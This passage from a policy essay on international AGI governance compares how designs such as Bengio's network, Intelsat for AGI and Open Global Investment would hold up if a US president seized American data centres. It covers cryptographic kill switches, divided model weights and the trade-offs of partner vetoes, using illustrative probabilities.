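Suppose a US president withdraws from each arrangement, sends federal officers into the data centres on American soil, and orders the engineers to keep working. Congress does not object, and the courts take months to rule. The table shows what each side would still have.

| Design | What the United States keeps | What still constrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Its own laboratories and everything the others have shared | Similar AI abroad, if the other members have enough chips |
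| Bridge-power partnership | All its own AI, since it never joined | Independent but probably weaker AI abroad |
| Intelsat for AGI, draft treaty only | Half the project's chips and any models stored on them | The other half of the chips |
| Intelsat for AGI, with switches and divided weights | The buildings, and chips it may be unable to use | The switches, the missing weights and the other half of the chips |
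| Open Global Investment, basic version | The company, its chips and its models | Lawsuits, and mostly for money |
| Open Global Investment, with foreign data centres and keys | The American sites, possibly shut down | Foreign governments that hold the keys and the other sites |
| US–Chinese arms control | All its own AI | China's freedom to resume its own programme |

The supermajority requirements in Intelsat for AGI, Bengio's ban on seeking dominance, a pledge not to nationalise a company and the inspections in O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* all depend on a government that still accepts them, so they are the first safeguards to fail. These commitments could give judges and officials grounds to resist, but they would not stop a data centre from running.

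The right kind of kill switch can give partner countries some control over American data centres. Officers could defeat a switch that waits for an "off" signal by unplugging a cable. Bostrom describes a better version, in which each partner country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres. The chips keep working only while enough messages arrive, so cutting the cable would shut them down. American engineers would still have physical access to the hardware and might eventually find a way around the lock. The switch might therefore protect the partners for months rather than permanently.

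Dividing the weights matters at least as much as the switches. The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, so a president who lost the project's chips would need only a copy of the model to run it in commercial data centres that had no switches. Encryption protects a stored copy well, but the chips normally have to hold the weights in usable form while the model runs, and someone who controls the building might extract them. Dividing the weights is the strongest protection in Forethought's proposal but also the least certain, because Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible".

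Bengio's network avoids this problem because it relies on other countries having an equally good model rather than on keeping the model from the United States. The arrangement would survive any seizure in America, but the partners would have to own far more chips than they do now and keep buying them every year.

### The cost of more vetoes

Any country given the power to stop the project for good reasons could also misuse it. Suppose eight partners each hold a key that can halt the project. In an ordinary year, each has a 5 percent chance of trying to halt it over an unrelated dispute, such as tariffs. If the United States seizes the data centres, each has a 50 percent chance of daring to use its key. These probabilities are invented and assume that the partners decide independently.

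| Partners needed to halt the project | Chance of a needless halt in a year | Chance of a halt after a US seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 86% |
| 6 | Below 0.001% | 14% |

Bostrom's example lets any two-thirds of the countries stop the data centres, as in the last row. This protects the project very well from quarrelsome allies but poorly from the United States. Three keys would do much better on these numbers, but Washington would be less likely to agree to them. Real partners would also consult one another, which could help them act together or let American pressure stop all of them from acting.

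Sharing control does not necessarily shrink the lead. Forethought expects a joint project to pool enough money and chips to pull further ahead of its rivals, and to secure supplies that the United States cannot produce alone. But slow votes and leaks could shorten the coalition's lead over China by months, and that lead is well under a year.

With a 70 percent chance of winning, the earlier formula required p, the chance of the United States staying liberal, to exceed 0.76. If shared control raised the value of an illiberal American lead from 10 to 40, the required p would fall to 0.64. But if the extra vetoes also cut the chance of winning to 60 percent, the required p would rise to 0.86. On these numbers, sharing control lowers the required p only if it reduces the chance of winning by less than about six percentage points.
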